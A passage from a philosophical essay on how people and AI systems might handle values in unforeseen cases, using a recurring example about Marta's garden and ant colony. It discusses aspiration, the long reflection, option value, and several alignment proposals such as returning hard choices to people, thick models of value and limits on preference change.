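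Induction also has difficulties. Marta's Saturdays are evidence that teaching matters, but they fit equally well with the conclusion that she likes being admired, or being outdoors in company. She can test these explanations by teaching indoors or teaching a class that ignores her. This is an advantage over reflection alone, where she might never have thought to test the difference. But she can't divide a dozen suffering ant colonies to see how she feels afterwards. If a case is rare or irreversible, she may have to decide before she has anything to generalise from.

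It is also unclear what pleasure is evidence of. A realist can say that pleasure sometimes indicates independent value, but a subjectivist has to explain why the pleasure of teaching should count for more than the intense pleasure of Carlsmith's bliss machines.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard discusses a slower kind of learning. She uses "aspiration" to mean the effort to acquire a value that one does not yet fully grasp. One of her examples is a student who takes a music course because she wants to learn to love classical music. She doesn't love it yet, so that love can't keep her awake during a symphony. She may promise herself a treat for staying to the end, but the treat is not her whole reason for being there. Callard says the student acts on a proleptic reason, one she knows she understands only in part and hopes to understand better.

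This differs from ambition, because an ambitious person who wants to be rich already knows well enough what is good about money. It also gives Marta, at nineteen, an alternative to entering the convent blindly. She could visit, follow the daily routine for a month, notice what she is failing to appreciate and try again.

Callard faces a dilemma about how a student can acquire a new value. If the new value follows from the student's old ones, she has not really acquired anything new. If it does not follow, her adopting it seems arbitrary. Callard answers that the student's present efforts make sense because of the value she is trying to reach, and that her later self, who grasps that value properly, sets the standard for her earlier self.

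This is a convincing description of how people learn to love music. But the later self also approves in cases that look like corruption. A reader who struggles through the egoist novel because she suspects it contains a deep insight may become an egoist and be grateful for the effort. A realist can say that music has a value which egoism lacks, but a subjectivist needs another way to tell the two cases apart. Aspiration also usually relies on teachers and traditions that give the learner a first glimpse of the value, but nobody can yet teach Marta what is good for an ant colony.

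### The long reflection

Some philosophers have proposed that humanity leave the largest questions about value for later. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), suggests that humanity should first reach existential security, where the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. People could then begin a long reflection on what kind of future would be best, and then try to bring it about. If humanity might survive for millions of years, even a few centuries of reflection would take up very little of that time.

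Ord thinks people need to be confident enough about the broad shape of their aims before they take each step that they can't reverse. He does not ask everyone to stop what they are doing and study philosophy, or to finish the reflection before they do anything ambitious.

William MacAskill has a similar ideal in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He worries about value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that nobody can change it. He doubts that a long reflection will ever take place but considers it an ideal worth approximating, and he favours political experiments, free exchange of ideas and other conditions that let better views spread. He also notes that, paradoxically, a society may have to lock in some institutions, such as rules that protect free debate, to prevent anyone from locking in their values.

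The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in a 2021 blog post, *"Long Reflection" Is Crazy Bad Idea*, arguing that only something like a world government, with great power to forbid change, could hold off irreversible developments for so long. Such a government might never give up that power, so the plan could close off the options it was meant to preserve for humanity. A defender can favour a weaker version, in which people delay only a few especially dangerous steps, but then has to say which ones.

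The pause might also change people's conclusions. Gloor makes this point about a person who reflects while the outside world stands still. No one there needs rescuing, so the person may never develop the determination that comes from seeing urgent suffering. Choosing values might feel more like writing a novel one has always wanted to write than like having a mission. A whole society that had achieved security could be affected in the same way. Its judgements might become calmer and fairer, or its members might forget what suffering was like.

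Present evidence gives little reason to assume that a long reflection would lead everyone to the same values. If the purpose of the reflection is to find a single final answer, there may not be one. A realist could still hope that an answer exists, but on an anti-realist view the outcome might depend on who took part and what they discussed first.

### Keeping options open without an endpoint

Much of the case for keeping options open still holds even if reflection has no endpoint. Suppose Marta could sell a field next to her garden now, or lease it for ten years and then sell it. Leasing would leave her 5,000 euros worse off. She thinks there is a 20% chance that botanists will discover during the lease that a very rare orchid depends on the field. All her acceptable idealised selves would give 40,000 euros to save the orchid. The expected benefit of waiting is 0.2 × 40,000 = 8,000 euros,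 which is more than the 5,000 she would lose, so she should lease. This argument relies only on some values that all these selves share and some facts that she has yet to learn, so she doesn't need a final theory of value.

Now suppose she expects to learn nothing about orchids, but thinks that in ten years she might prefer a playground to a reserve, and that neither preference would be an improvement on the other. Waiting then gives her no better information about what the field is worth. She would be paying 5,000 euros to let her later self make a different choice.

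She might still want to do so out of respect for that later self. The reason is stronger when other people will have to live with the result. If Marta's niece will inherit the garden, it seems fair to leave her some say in it, whether or not she will know more about value than Marta does. Future generations have a similar claim. They may also develop concepts that nobody has now, and keeping a species alive lets them decide what it is worth in terms they understand.

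But keeping options open can also do harm. While Marta waits to decide about the drain, her cellar floods every winter and a neighbour with bad lungs may get worse. Avoiding all irreversible steps would also have ruled out eradicating smallpox, which was good on almost every reasonable view. And some options disappear if nobody takes them. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when the delay does little harm, the step is irreversible and people expect to learn something relevant. The last condition is hard to judge in a completely unforeseen case, because Marta would have to estimate how useful it will be to learn something she can't yet describe.

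### Machines that return hard choices

Writers on AI face the same problem in practice, since they want machines to act well in situations their designers did not foresee. In a 2025 draft, Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and return them to people. She thinks present designs get value wrong in two ways. They pursue values through measurable substitutes, and they treat any two comparable options as equal unless one is better.

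Chang illustrates the use of substitutes with a recruitment program at Amazon. The company wanted the best candidates, but the program looked for people who resembled its previous hires, most of whom were men. As a result, it marked down applications that mentioned, for example, a women's chess club. Chang wants machines to work with judgements about value instead, such as a reliable colleague's judgement that a candidate is creative.

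A machine of the kind she describes can choose one option, choose the other, toss a coin, or treat the case as a hard choice. Suppose it is comparing two job applicants. Arun is more productive, while Bing is more creative and works better in a team. The machine classes them as on a par and refers the case to the hiring committee. If the committee commits to productivity on behalf of the firm, the machine increases the weight of productivity just enough to put Arun ahead, and uses the new weight in later cases. If the committee drifts towards Arun without committing, the machine records the result and continues to treat such pairs as hard.

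Chang insists that the commitment must be real. Even a perfect prediction of the committee's decision could not replace it, because on her view the act of committing creates the value. If she is right, this is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which relies on what people *would* decide under better conditions. A machine might predict that an idealised Marta would commit herself to her brother, but the actual Marta has not done so.

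The proposal handles some new cases well. Two applicants may combine familiar strengths in a way nobody has met before, and the machine can still classify them as on a par and ask for help. The machine is less reliable when something new matters that its criteria leave out. Suppose it advises Marta on her garden using three criteria: wildlife, children's play and expense. Since the drain would keep her cellar dry and both halves of the ant colony would survive, it classifies the choice as easy and recommends digging. It would have returned the question to Marta only if its criteria had already included injury to the colony as something that might matter.

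Chang recognises that nobody can list all the relevant considerations in advance, a point she traces to Aristotle. This is one reason she prefers small systems, each for a range of situations in which the same values are at stake. Somebody must still notice when a new situation falls outside that range. Engineers were building versions of her model in 2025, and she acknowledged considerable difficulties.

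### Recording the reasons behind values

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the trouble to how machines and institutions represent what people care about. A ranking of preferences records that Marta prefers the meadow to the lawn, but not why. It does not distinguish a considered value from an addiction or a passing fashion. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct preferences for bias or missing information, but Edelman and colleagues object that the standards for these corrections come from outside the ranking, which does not determine what counts as full information.

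Written principles contain more detail, but a phrase such as "be helpful" can support several answers when a student asks for help with a take-home exam. The paper therefore recommends "thick models of value", which represent a value's structure, including what justifies it, how it relates to other values and which social practices give it meaning. They also specify what would make one value an improvement on another. A new value might correct an omission in an old one, or explain when each of two conflicting values should take priority. For example, respect for the listener may explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

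Klingefjord and colleagues developed one method, which is to interview people about what they pay attention to when they make a difficult choice. Participants considered how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. The researchers wanted to get past slogans about abortion and learn what people would consider when choosing their words, such as whether the answer is kind or supportive.

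Edelman and colleagues claim that models of this sort will guide decisions in new situations because they include the reasons behind a value. This is plausible in many cases, but Marta's reasons for caring about native species conflict over the orchid that botanists replanted. A record of those reasons would show why the case is difficult but would not settle it.

Stepwise improvement has a similar limit. Marta's view of injury leaves out the possibility that a colony might suffer as a whole. She could correct this by considering either the cut or how the two halves do later. Both changes correct the old view, but they support different decisions about the drain. Kanwal and Tran also complain that the full-stack proposal describes what coherence between people, machines and institutions should look like, but not how to produce it. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as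 "still mostly theoretical".

### A floor in place of an extrapolation

Kazeev and Phan want AI to be competent within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Unlike coherent extrapolated volition, this minimum standard does not depend on predicting what humanity would want. They argue that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal, so we can agree on them without agreeing about ends. Extrapolation also requires accuracy and competence, since a machine has to get the facts right to work out what people would want if they knew more.

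Of the floor's four requirements, competence is the goal. The machine should help the user as well as it can without breaking the other three, and decline the request if it can't satisfy them all. Kazeev and Phan apply the floor even when it conflicts with idealised values. People often do better with flattering illusions about themselves, so an idealised humanity might approve of some lies told out of kindness, but the floor would still forbid the machine from telling such lies.

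This makes the standard firmer but fits awkwardly with their claim that people aspire to it on reflection. If further reflection led people to approve of kind lies, Kazeev and Phan would have to rely on the argument that honesty is useful for nearly every purpose. Someone who wanted to keep a comforting belief might disagree with that argument.

Only some parts of the floor extend well to unforeseen cases. The paper defines honesty partly by the machine's own estimates of what is true, so the machine can avoid misleading Marta about ant colonies even if nobody had thought about them. Lawfulness gives less guidance where no law yet covers colonies. Competence gives none on the central question, because Kazeev and Phan measure it by the user's goal, and Marta does not know what her goal should be.

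When the floor does not settle a disagreement, they recommend presenting the range of reasonable views. The machine could explain to Marta why a vet and a beekeeper might judge the drain differently. It could also decline to answer and stay within its limits, but the cellar would still flood. The floor covers how the machine should behave towards someone with a hard choice, and on this subject the choice remains Marta's.

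### Conditions on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran observe that AI systems influence what people want. A weekend of video recommendations may turn someone mildly curious about a singer into an obsessed fan. Kanwal and Tran think AI systems can't avoid such influence, so they set conditions on how a person's preferences may change over time. The changes should remain coherent, the person should endorse them on reflection, and they should rest on sound beliefs. There should also be limits on manipulation, and people should keep the power to act when they are uncertain.

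In their model, a machine's actions and the way it presents information affect the world and the person's beliefs and preferences all at once. Preferences have several layers, from short-term wants to goals, commitments and general values. The machine tries to improve the person's well-being over a whole period, but only in ways that meet the conditions.

The condition of inner coherence limits conflict between the layers. If *D*ₜ measures the conflict at time *t*, the total over the period, *J* = Σₜ γᵗ*D*ₜ, must stay below some limit ε. Here γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 gives later conflicts less weight. Another condition limits how dissatisfied the person may be with what happened, as judged by their preferences at the end of the period.

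Both conditions would exclude many familiar harms. A machine that encouraged Marta to scroll through garden videos all night, when she wanted to sleep and later regretted it, would do badly on both. But someone must choose the limits, and unforeseen cases make this difficult. Suppose a machine tells Marta that ant colonies can suffer, and for six months she is torn between wanting a dry cellar and her concern for the ants. If this conflict measures 0.4 each month and γ is 1, the total is 2.4. With a limit of 2, the machine should not have told her, since saying nothing would have caused no conflict and telling her exceeded the limit.

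Kanwal and Tran could answer that silence would violate the requirement of sound beliefs. That seems right, but the conditions are then in tension, and someone has to decide how much inner conflict a new moral idea may cause. Marta's six months of inner conflict might be a sign that she is taking the ants seriously.

Judging by final preferences brings back the problem of self-ratification, since someone the turf salesman has thoroughly converted will have no regrets. The limits on manipulation are meant to prevent this, but to apply them we have to tell a machine that manipulates Marta into caring about colonies from one that helps her see something she had missed. If her earlier values allow either attitude towards the ants, her approval can't settle which the machine has done, because she would probably approve in both cases.
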